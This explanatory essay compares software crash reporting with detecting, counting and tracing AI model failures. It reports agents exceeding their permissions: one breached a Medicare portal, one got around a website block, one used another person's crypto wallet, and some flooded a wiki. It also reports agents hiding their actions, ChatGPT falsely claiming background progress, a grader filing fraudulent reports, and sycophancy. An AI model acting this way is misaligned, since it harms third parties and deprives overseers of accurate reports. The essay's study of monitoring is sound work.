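In March 2026, Gabriele Svelto, who works on Firefox's crash reports, estimated that about 25,000 of the roughly 470,000 crash reports Mozilla had received in a week, or 5%, showed signs of a bit flip.

Suppose Firefox stores a table at address 6,000,000, and a faulty memory chip changes one bit of the number that records this address. Firefox might then try to read the table at address 1,099,517,627,776, where there is nothing, and crash. Mozilla's software takes the bad address from the crash report and flips each of its bits in turn. If one of the results is an address that Firefox was really using, a flipped bit may have caused the crash. A software bug could occasionally produce such an address too, so a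 match doesn't prove that the memory was faulty.

Mozilla therefore checks the first test with a second one. After a crash, Firefox can write patterns into the user's memory and read them back. This memory test found one real hardware fault for every two crashes that the first test had flagged, even though it covers at most one gigabyte and stops after three seconds. This is good evidence that bad hardware caused many of the flagged crashes. The evidence would be stronger if we also knew how often the memory test finds faults after crashes that were not flagged.

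Svelto thinks the true number of hardware crashes is probably at least twice the number flagged. Doubling the flagged 5% gives the widely repeated figure of "up to 10%", which rises to about 15% if crashes in which the computer ran out of memory or another resource are left out. The 5% was counted, but the doubling is Svelto's expert judgment. There is good reason to adjust upwards, because some Firefox code stops in an orderly way when it finds something wrong with its data, and by then the bad address that would have revealed the flipped bit is gone.

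These are shares of crashes, and the share of users with bad memory is probably smaller. If ten out of 1,000 users have faulty memory and crash ten times each because of it, while the other 990 crash 900 times in total for other reasons, hardware causes 10% of the crashes but affects 1% of the users. Mozilla can't easily correct for this because it designed its reports so that nobody could trace them to a particular person. Svelto's impression is that most of the affected computers have a single bad bit and don't send many reports each.

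Faulty memory also leads programmers to blame the wrong code. Firefox's garbage collector, which finds memory that the browser no longer needs, reads so much data that it is especially likely to encounter a bad bit. Svelto began looking into the problem because colleagues who worked on the garbage collector were trying to explain crashes that seemed impossible, and that no change to their code would have fixed.

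In reply to Svelto, a developer of a popular phone app described getting many crashes that each occurred only once, and handling them by the rule "one crash is zero crashes". The rule avoids a lot of wasted work, but a security team can't safely follow it, because a single report can reveal a flaw, as one did at Microsoft in 2008.

### A processor with a known fault

Hardware crashes are easier to deal with when many computers have the same fault. In 2007, WER began receiving reports of internal processor errors from computers with one type of processor. The manufacturer had already documented the fault, but did not know how often it occurred until Microsoft shared the data.

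The manufacturer wrote new microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works, and Microsoft distributed it through Windows Update on the tenth day. Within two days, reports had fallen to 20% of their peak, according to Glerum and colleagues.

A software update can't repair a customer's defective memory chip, so the software company can at most tell the customer to replace it. Svelto plans to add such a warning to Firefox but worries that it could look like one of the many scam warnings about broken computers.

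### Bugs that disappear when someone looks

Programmers normally study a crash by making it happen again. That often fails with a race condition, a bug that causes trouble only when two threads do things in an unlucky order. Cui, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *REPT*, describe one in Python, a programming language. When Python reads a file, it sets aside a block of memory, loads the file into it and then calculates where the block ends. Suppose two threads do this for the same file at almost the same time:

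1. The first thread sets aside 8,000 bytes and starts loading the file.
2. The second thread replaces this block with one of 1,000 bytes.
3. The first thread finishes and calculates the end of the block by adding 8,000 to the start of the new one.

Python now treats the block as 7,000 bytes longer than it is, and crashes when it reads too far. If the first thread had finished slightly sooner, nothing would have gone wrong. Running Python in a debugger or adding logging code slows the threads down, which may change the order and make the bug vanish. Programmers call such bugs Heisenbugs, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, whom people associate with the idea that observing something changes it.

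Programmers can look for a pattern in many reports of a crash like this instead of reproducing it. One Windows programmer was investigating a problem with a lock, a marker that only one thread can hold at a time. Microsoft wrote a test to identify which thread held the lock in a memory dump, and ran it on 10,000 dumps to see whether it was always the same thread. This led to a fix and a new rule for grouping crashes.

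### Working backwards from a crash

A programmer with only one memory dump usually traces the bad value back through the code to find where it came from. *RETracer* (Cui, Peinado and colleagues, 2016) automates this. Suppose one function leaves a memory address blank, a second passes it on, and a third crashes trying to use it. RETracer works backward through the instructions from the bad address to the first function, which it reports as the cause.

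The researchers compared RETracer with !analyze, the tool WER had used until then, on 140 bugs that Microsoft had fixed. They counted a tool as right if the fix had changed the function it identified or a closely related one. !analyze was wrong on 73 of the bugs and RETracer on 22. In half of RETracer's mistakes, the function that needed fixing was no longer on the stack, so RETracer could not have identified it.

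Microsoft made RETracer its main tool for grouping crashes in February 2015. It soon found a serious bug in the file system of a preview version of Windows 10. !analyze treated the file system's code as trusted and had attributed the crashes to various other companies' drivers that called it, so reports of the same bug were split across several buckets.

RETracer also showed that a tool can group crashes correctly and still identify the wrong cause. It put millions of Internet Explorer crashes into one group and attributed them to a Windows function that manages locks. The actual cause was a malicious program that had been shifting data on the stack to a position where the function could not use it, so any thread that used this kind of lock could crash. !analyze had scattered the crashes across many buckets, which Microsoft had considered unsolvable. After RETracer grouped the crashes, engineers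 thought to check how the data on every thread's stack was positioned, and found the malicious program.

A dump doesn't show what the program did before it crashed, and many instructions destroy the information needed to work it out. REPT, a later tool from some of the same researchers, gets help from the processor. Some Intel chips can record which path a program takes through its code, at a typical cost of less than 2% in speed. REPT combines this record with the dump to reconstruct the values the program was using. Consider a program that takes three steps:

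1. Set B to 1.
2. Add B to A.
3. Set B to 0.

The dump shows only the final values, A = 3 and B = 0. Going backwards from these, we can't tell what B was before the third step erased it. But we know that B was 1 by going forwards from the first step, so A must have been 3 − 1 = 2 before the second step. REPT goes back and forth like this until it can't recover anything more, correcting earlier guesses when it finds a contradiction.

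REPT recovered an average of 92% of the values in bugs where the researchers knew the correct ones. It was useful for 14 of 16 bugs, including the one in Python. It failed on a freeze in LibreOffice, an office program, because an endless loop had filled the recording and pushed out everything earlier. Cui and colleagues had to test REPT on bugs they could reproduce, so it may work less well on those that can't be reproduced, where it is needed most. But it did help with at least one of these, a bug in Microsoft's Edge browser that had gone unfixed for almost two years because developers couldn't reproduce it. With REPT, one of them found the cause and fixed it in a few minutes.

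The recording has to be on before the crash. Microsoft switches it on for selected computers after a developer asks, so a bug has to happen again on one of them to be recorded.

### Language models as detectives

Language models can read both the crash report and the source code. *KernelDiag* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Linux kernel crashes. In one, Linux opened a damaged disk image, and the function that should have rejected it accepted it. Another function crashed later when it tried to use the damaged data. The crash report mentioned neither the faulty function nor its source file.

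KernelDiag gives separate AI agents the crash report, the system's log and the list of requests that programs had made to the kernel. In this case, the log showed that a checksum had failed when Linux opened the image, which pointed to the code that should have stopped there. Each agent searches the source code and maps how one event could have led to another. KernelDiag then combines the maps to identify the likely faulty code. Its first choice was the right file for 66% of the crashes and the right function for 33%.

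That is impressive for a program with over 40 million lines of code, but a developer who trusted the first choice of function would be misled two times out of three. The task would also be harder with ordinary crash reports, because automated tests had produced these crashes and the exact requests that triggered them were available.

Finding the cause is harder than stopping the crash. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), the best agent stopped 74% of a set of Linux kernel crashes, but only about 20% of its fixes were equivalent to the developers' own. Agents produced equivalent fixes 25% more often for bugs that developers had fixed before the model's training data ended. They may have remembered some of the fixes, although the older bugs could also have been easier.

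*Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap. Researchers examined 100 crash reports to which a model had added an explanation and a suggested repair. When the model worked as an agent, 41% of its repairs matched the real fix, compared with 29% when it only answered a prompt. The other repairs would have prevented the crash in a different way. In a larger automated evaluation, the agent completely explained the cause for only 35% of the reports, though 77% of the original reports also had an incomplete explanation. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the success rates are probably higher now.

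There are often several good ways to correct a bug, so a different fix may still be a good one. But some fixes stop a crash by hiding its cause. For example, a model could stop Ruth's crash by making Word skip any footnote whose table is missing. Microsoft would no longer receive reports of the crash, but Ruth's contract would be missing a footnote.

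## Do AI failures happen often enough, and visibly enough, to be counted?

Suppose Ruth, the lawyer whose copy of Word crashed, uploads a 40-page lease to a chatbot and asks how much notice the tenant must give. The lease requires 60 days, but the chatbot answers 30. Nothing crashes, so the company that runs the chatbot records a successful reply. If Ruth trusts the answer, nobody notices the error until the landlord objects.

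The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Its answers are partly random, so if Ruth asked again, she might well get the right number. Even very rare mistakes like this can happen often, because popular models answer billions of questions a day. If one answer in a million contains a particular mistake, a billion questions produce about 1,000 examples of it.

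Many AI failures are therefore frequent enough to count. The harder condition is that they report themselves.

### How developers hear about failures

Users are the simplest source of failure reports. OpenAI's ChatGPT lets them rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Pressing a button is much easier than telephoning Microsoft was in 1990, but both depend on the user noticing the problem. A user has no reason to press thumbs-down on a wrong answer that looks right.

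Developers also use classifiers, programs that read conversations and flag the ones that seem harmful. Like the exception in a crash report, a classifier can raise an alarm without the user's help, but its flag is a guess, whereas a processor can detect an invalid operation with certainty. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) compared the classifiers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with a language model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of similar conversations. However, the classifiers often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They were also meant to detect users breaking Anthropic's rules, so they would not be expected to catch an error such as a wrong notice period.

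Clio itself is a system for grouping conversations, which makes it the nearest thing to WER's buckets. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Clio turns the summaries into embeddings and groups the ones that are close together.
3. A model reads some examples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

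Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category.

A WER label identifies where a program failed, whereas Clio usually groups conversations by what the user wanted. Ruth's conversation would probably be grouped with thousands of others about reviewing contracts, including those in which the chatbot got everything right. Grouping can still reveal things that no single conversation shows. For example, Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but together they showed that somebody was running a network of automated accounts to produce spam.

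To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. At that setting, the results would omit a failure that appeared in 49 conversations. Anthropic turns the minimum off for safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It would not have helped with a case like the single crash report that led Microsoft to a dangerous flaw in 2008.

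OpenAI has a similar system that looks for failures directly. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how language models read past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming more upset, then tried to determine whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. In one conversation, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred. ChatGPT named a different earthquake, and when the user objected, it insisted there had been no recent earthquake in the area. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened as in other conversations.

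The system can use a user's worsening mood like a software exception, to identify conversations that deserve a closer look. Sheahan reports that the models also found some failures the users did not seem to have noticed. But Ruth left the conversation happy, so her conversation might never have attracted attention.

### Databases and forms

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI failures drawn from news coverage. A typical entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), concerns a model that deleted people's files without their consent. An AI system wrote the summary and classified the case as an incident. Such databases preserve useful examples, but their counts are a poor guide to which failures are most common, because they include only failures that interested a journalist. Microsoft had much the same problem when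 it relied on reports from its loudest customers.

People who find a flaw can also report it themselves, if they can work out where to send the report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories, and many AI researchers did not know that some of the systems existed. Longpre and others had already complained in 2025 that reporting was neither simple nor consistent.

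The forms often miss information that a crash reporter would collect automatically. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's exact version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through its maker's website or another company's product. Most forms have a standard field only for the model's name. Someone using a chatbot inside another company's app may not know which version of the model they are using.

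Longpre and colleagues designed a single form that can send the same report to several companies and databases. The form is especially useful for flaws that affect many companies' models, because the organisations that receive reports don't normally share them. It makes it easier to report a problem someone has found, but doesn't help with problems that nobody notices.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

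A company may test a model on a few thousand questions before releasing it to a public that asks billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test which failures would appear at a much larger scale.

Because a model's answers are partly random, each question has some probability, p, of producing a particular bad answer. Developers can estimate p by asking the question many times or, with less computation, by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. They can estimate the risk even for a question that has never yet produced that answer, which is impossible for an undiscovered bug.

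Most of the danger comes from the questions with the highest p, and a larger set of questions will usually include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that −ln p for the worst question shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which the factor is 0.75:

| Number of questions | −ln p for the worst one | Chance that it gets a bad answer | Source |
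|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

The researchers give each question a score of −ln(−ln p), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high, and extend a straight line through the points. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives a reason to expect a straight line, because the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these produces such a line.

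Extending a line beyond the data is risky, as the search for power laws in crash reports showed, so Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of questions. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 questions designed to get a model to explain how to make it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000.

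The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but the probabilities ranged over many powers of ten, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the questions.

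The difference was greater when they forecast how many questions would have a p above a fixed level, such as 50%. The tail method was typically off by a factor of six or seven and the bell curve by a factor of thousands, so one can evidently learn very little about the worst questions from typical ones.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by only 0.05 on average. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do in a real situation.

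Small risks can also add up even when no single question is especially dangerous. If people ask ten million questions, and each has a one in a million chance of getting a certain bad answer, the chance that at least one person gets that answer is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99%.

Jones and colleagues assumed that people would ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test, much as Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that people would keep using a program in the same way. That assumption may not hold, because attackers change their methods when the old ones fail and ordinary users find new things to do with a model. The tests used models from 2024 and covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. The method also requires a way to recognise a bad answer. Jones and colleagues could search for telltale words, but no single word would show that an answer gives the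 wrong notice period.

### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (November 2026) measured how often current models fail at easy tasks. They wrote 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. People answered 91% of the originals correctly. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

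Kelly and colleagues report both the share of correct answers and a much stricter score, the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right four times in a row. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions six times and gets 23 of the 24 answers right, an accuracy of 96%. For the question with one wrong answer, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and five of them avoid the mistake. The strict score for the family is therefore 5/15, or 33%.

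| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct every time across a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The best models were more accurate than the people on a single try. Much of the drop in the last column occurs simply because a model has 16 chances to make a mistake. The drop still matters to a company that wants to use a model for the same task thousands of times without anyone checking.

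About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. A developer who received a complaint about one of the inconsistent questions could ask it again, get the right answer and conclude that the user was mistaken, a problem programmers also have with race conditions.

The failures were also specific to individual questions. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail its close variants, yet different models often failed the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions. Something about that variant was hard for the models, even though reviewers had checked that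 it followed the same logic as the others.

### Do a few causes dominate?

Microsoft's method worked because a few bugs caused most of the crashes. Kelly and colleagues found what looks like a similar pattern in AI errors. Mistakes in seeing what was in an image made up 73% of the wrong answers, including 31% in which the model misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% in which it miscounted objects.

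However, this is weak evidence of the kind of skew Ballmer described. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 58% of the final questions included an image. In ordinary use, most failures might be of some other kind. The categories are also very broad. "Miscounting objects" is a category like "used an invalid memory address", which many different bugs can cause. A language model assigned the causes, although a second one agreed with it 84% of the time.

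Sheahan's method finds failures in real conversations and groups them by theme, so it could in principle produce a better answer. But Sheahan published examples without saying how many failures belonged to each group. Comparing AI with Office 2010 would require a random sample of failures from everyday use, sorted by causes narrow enough to fix. Neither study provides that, so neither can show whether 1% of causes produce half of the failures.

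### Wrong answers that look like answers

Kelly and colleagues' data also show how few failures a computer could detect by itself. Of 5,823 failed attempts, 95% were ordinary wrong answers. In 3%, a safety system blocked the answer, and in 2%, the model ran out of space before giving one. Technical errors accounted for 0.1%. Only the last three kinds could trigger an automatic report without anyone knowing the correct answer.

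The wrong answers were often nearly right. In 40% of failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. The responses seldom showed that a model was stuck, and only 4% of the wrong ones gave no definite answer. A programmer can make a spreadsheet check its own totals, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no comparable check.

### The update that users preferred

User ratings can also be misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

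OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Training scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

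The new model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version, and they seemed to like the new one. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and user-test results and released it.

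The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about a day.

Suppose 1,000 people describe a bad business plan to ChatGPT. The old version points out the problems, and 600 of them like the answer. The new version calls the plan brilliant, and 700 like it. The ratings improve even though all 1,000 people get worse advice. Repeating the test with a million people would make the result more precise and the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Microsoft undercounts failures when Windows users refuse to send crash reports, whereas OpenAI's ratings recorded this kind of failure as a success.

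OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback that weekend, so the feedback may have helped to reveal the problem as well as cause it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It was fortunate that the change was so obvious, because a model that flattered people only slightly more than before might have stayed in use much longer, with good ratings throughout.

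OpenAI later added a sycophancy test to its release process. Like an assert, the test can catch this failure only because somebody had already recognised it.

### Eighty-four days

Many companies now use models as agents, which can browse the web, run programs and carry out long tasks without supervision. An agent can do harm while every computer involved works normally.

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It had found a way, without an account or password, to make the server run instructions sent through the public part of the site (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). The model reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records (EconoTimes,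 *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days later. About two-thirds of that delay passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. It discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old training and testing activity because of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then waited almost four more weeks so that it could finish its investigation. It has since said it should have shared its early findings sooner, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

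Better detection would have shortened the first part of the delay but not the second, which resulted from a decision. After the message arrived in a public inbox that staff checked once a day, the Australian agency took another 12 days to ask OpenAI for details.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a government website blocked an agent, which found a way around the block and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on June 26, a model found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet online and used it to pay for something it needed for a task. OpenAI found out in September.

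Outside researchers discovered one episode before OpenAI had disclosed it. They found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour when it doesn't look like an ordinary security incident.

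The 19 cases are therefore a minimum, and we can't estimate how often agents misbehave without also knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. If the 19 cases came from a million tasks, the known failure rate would be about one in 53,000, and if they came from a billion, about one in 53 million. Other companies may have published fewer cases because their agents behave better or because they have looked less carefully.

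### When the model reports on its own work

People who give an agent a long task often rely on its own account of what it did. Sheahan describes a conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on something in the background and said when it would be ready, although it could not work in the background. The user waited for hours and asked it to hurry before it admitted this. A failure count based on ChatGPT's progress reports would have missed the problem.

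*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond what it was supposed to do and took steps to avoid detection or hide its actions. These 25 cases show that a count based on agents' own reports could miss some of the worst failures. They do not show how often misbehaving agents conceal what they have done, because METR collected striking cases from many sources.

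A second model is a useful check only if it is reliable. OpenAI uses models to grade other models' work during training. The grader in the hospital case did not consistently object to how the agent had obtained the data, and it marked some of the agent's answers correct. On October 6, another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a scoring program misses a successful cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time. If so, missing a failure during training is worse than missing one in ordinary software, because the cheat could become more common, whereas an unreported bug in Word keeps causing crashes at the same rate.

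Tests before release have a further weakness, since a model may behave differently when it recognises that somebody is testing it.

### What the logs make possible

Agents are in some ways easier to study than crashing programs, because an agent's log can show everything the agent did before a failure, which a minidump can't, and often includes the model's written reasoning. In both the hospital and the cryptocurrency cases, the model questioned in writing whether it was acting ethically or had permission, then went ahead.

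OpenAI had kept these records, so it could discover in August what an agent had done in June. The evidence of the Medicare breach had existed from the first day, but nobody had looked at it. OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring to all of its models' activity during evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that uses reward signals).

Some of agents' work is also easy to check. If an agent writes a program, developers can test it, and if the finished program crashes on a customer's computer, an ordinary crash reporter will record the crash. But a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. One ChatGPT user asked for an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows instead of particular cells. Excel reported no error, but the user lost all of their data.

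The most promising development is that models can read far more conversations than people can. At the price Tamkin and colleagues paid for summarising in 2024, processing 100 million conversations would cost about $49,000, though looking carefully for mistakes would cost more. The models are also getting better at this work. Sheahan tested three generations of OpenAI's models against human experts' judgments, and each generation was better than the last at finding real failures without raising false alarms.

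False alarms are a serious problem when failures are rare. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. It warns customers that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. Suppose ten out of a million conversations contain a serious failure. A monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alarms, more than 1,000 for each failure it catches. A slower, more careful model could then review the flagged conversations. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine failures, about 108 conversations would be left, which a person could read in a day or two. The second review helps less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

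A second model would have a good chance of catching the wrong answer Ruth received, because the lease is in the conversation and the model can look up the clause. If Ruth had described the lease from memory instead, the second model would have no lease text to check the answer against.

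## Can an AI failure be traced to a cause and fixed?

Suppose a second model catches the wrong answer in Ruth's conversation. The company that runs the chatbot wants to know why the chatbot answered 30 days when the lease requires 60. Perhaps the software that passes documents to the model cut off the last ten pages, including the notice clause. That would be an ordinary bug, and a programmer could find and correct the faulty line. But perhaps the model received the whole lease and still answered 30 because of something it learned in training. Then no line of code is at fault, and it is much less clear what to change.

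### Three causes of one complaint

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and an executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model:

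| Change | Purpose | What users noticed | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Less intelligent answers | March 4 to April 7 |
| Deleting old reasoning after an hour's break | Cheaper to resume work | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices | March 26 to April 10 |
| A word limit in the instructions | Shorter answers | Worse code | April 16 to April 20 |

Reducing the reasoning was a deliberate trade-off. Claude usually gives better answers when it reasons for longer, but it sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting was much faster and only slightly worse. Users disagreed, and the company eventually reversed the change.

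The deletions were a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning so that it can see why it made each change to a program. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when somebody came back after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again at every later step. A programmer back from lunch might therefore see Claude edit a file and then lose track of why. The bug also stopped the service from reusing text it had already processed, which probably explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

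The word limit was a sentence in plain English telling the model to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more.

Nothing crashed, so there was no stack trace to separate these causes, and all three led people to complain that Claude had got worse. Software that sorted the complaints by wording might well have put them in one bucket. Two of the changes also overlapped for 12 days. When Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting on April 7, the deletions were still making Claude forgetful, so anyone who looked only at the number of complaints might have concluded that the setting was harmless.

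Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It affected only sessions that had sat idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most of those. Finding the cause took more than a week.

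The word limit had passed several weeks of tests. To find its effect, engineers used ablation, which meant removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop.

A drop that small is easy to miss. Suppose a model completes 70% of its test tasks, and a new instruction lowers this to 67%. If engineers test each version on 500 separate tasks, chance alone will typically make the two scores differ by about three percentage points. With 10,000 tasks each, chance accounts for only about 0.7 points, so the drop is easy to detect.

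Once the engineers knew the causes, the repairs were simple. They restored the old setting, corrected the deletion code and removed the word limit. They also had two models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's instructions separately on each model, and credits users who sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

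### What attribution means for a trained model

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The training data often consists of pairs of answers, with one marked as better. The AI company Goodfire compares such a dataset to a program for the model, but one whose instructions nobody can simply read and debug. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data, quotes this comparison.

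Researchers have therefore looked for the causes of bad behaviour in several places, each with its own test:

| Suspected cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A line in the prompt | Remove the line and ask again |
| Some of the training examples | Remove them and retrain the model |
| A reward used in training | Change the reward and retrain the model |
| A feature, meaning a pattern of activity inside the model | Strengthen or weaken it while the model runs |

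Engineers can remove a line from a prompt in minutes, as they did with the word limit. Retraining a large model to check every suspicious example would cost far too much, so researchers need a cheaper way to identify likely causes.

### Which examples taught it that?

The easiest failure to trace is a false fact learned from a few training examples. *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, includes an experiment in which researchers planted false facts in the training data, for instance by changing Italy to Canada. Attribution methods ranked the examples by their likely influence, and the researchers removed the top ten for each subject and retrained the model. *DATE-LM* reports that the retrained model repeated the false facts less often than when simpler methods chose which examples to remove.

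A general habit is harder to trace. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that the effect of a single training example is spread thinly across a model's many parameters, so it is hard to distinguish from noise.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an attempt with OLMo 2 7B, a small model from Ai2. During training on preferences, the model began to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. The method works roughly like this:

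1. Record the model's internal activity before and after the training, and calculate the average difference.
2. For each pair of training answers, calculate the difference in activity between the preferred answer and the rejected one.
3. Rank the pairs by how closely their difference matches the overall one.
4. Remove the highest-ranked pairs and retrain the model.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 30,000 examples eliminated 63% of the behaviour. Applying the same method to sycophancy, by removing 60,000 examples, left the model as sycophantic as before. The paper suggests that the habit may come from small contributions by a great many examples. If so, it can't be traced to a single example the way a crash can be traced to a single line of code.

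The failure could also have come from the method. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution methods on a behaviour with a known cause. A small model learned to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Ten examples introduced the link, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it by giving a bonus to some of the attempts that contained QZXBT. In earlier runs with a very similar set-up, removing the attempts that had earned the bonus and retraining reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other attempts made no difference, so the bonus attempts were a cause.

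About 40% of the attempts that the attribution methods selected had earned the bonus, compared with 9% of a random selection. But Nautiyal also tried ranking attempts only by how much training adjusted the model at that point, ignoring QZXBT. This crude ranking did at least as well as the best attribution method in two of three runs.

The methods had mostly found the moments when the model was learning anything at all. Among attempts from those moments, they did hardly better than chance. This is much like blaming a device driver for a crash without checking how many computers that don't crash have the same driver. Nautiyal used one small model and one artificial habit, so other cases may give better results, but a high score in such a test still needs to be checked by comparing attempts from only the moments when the model was learning.

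### The villain inside the model

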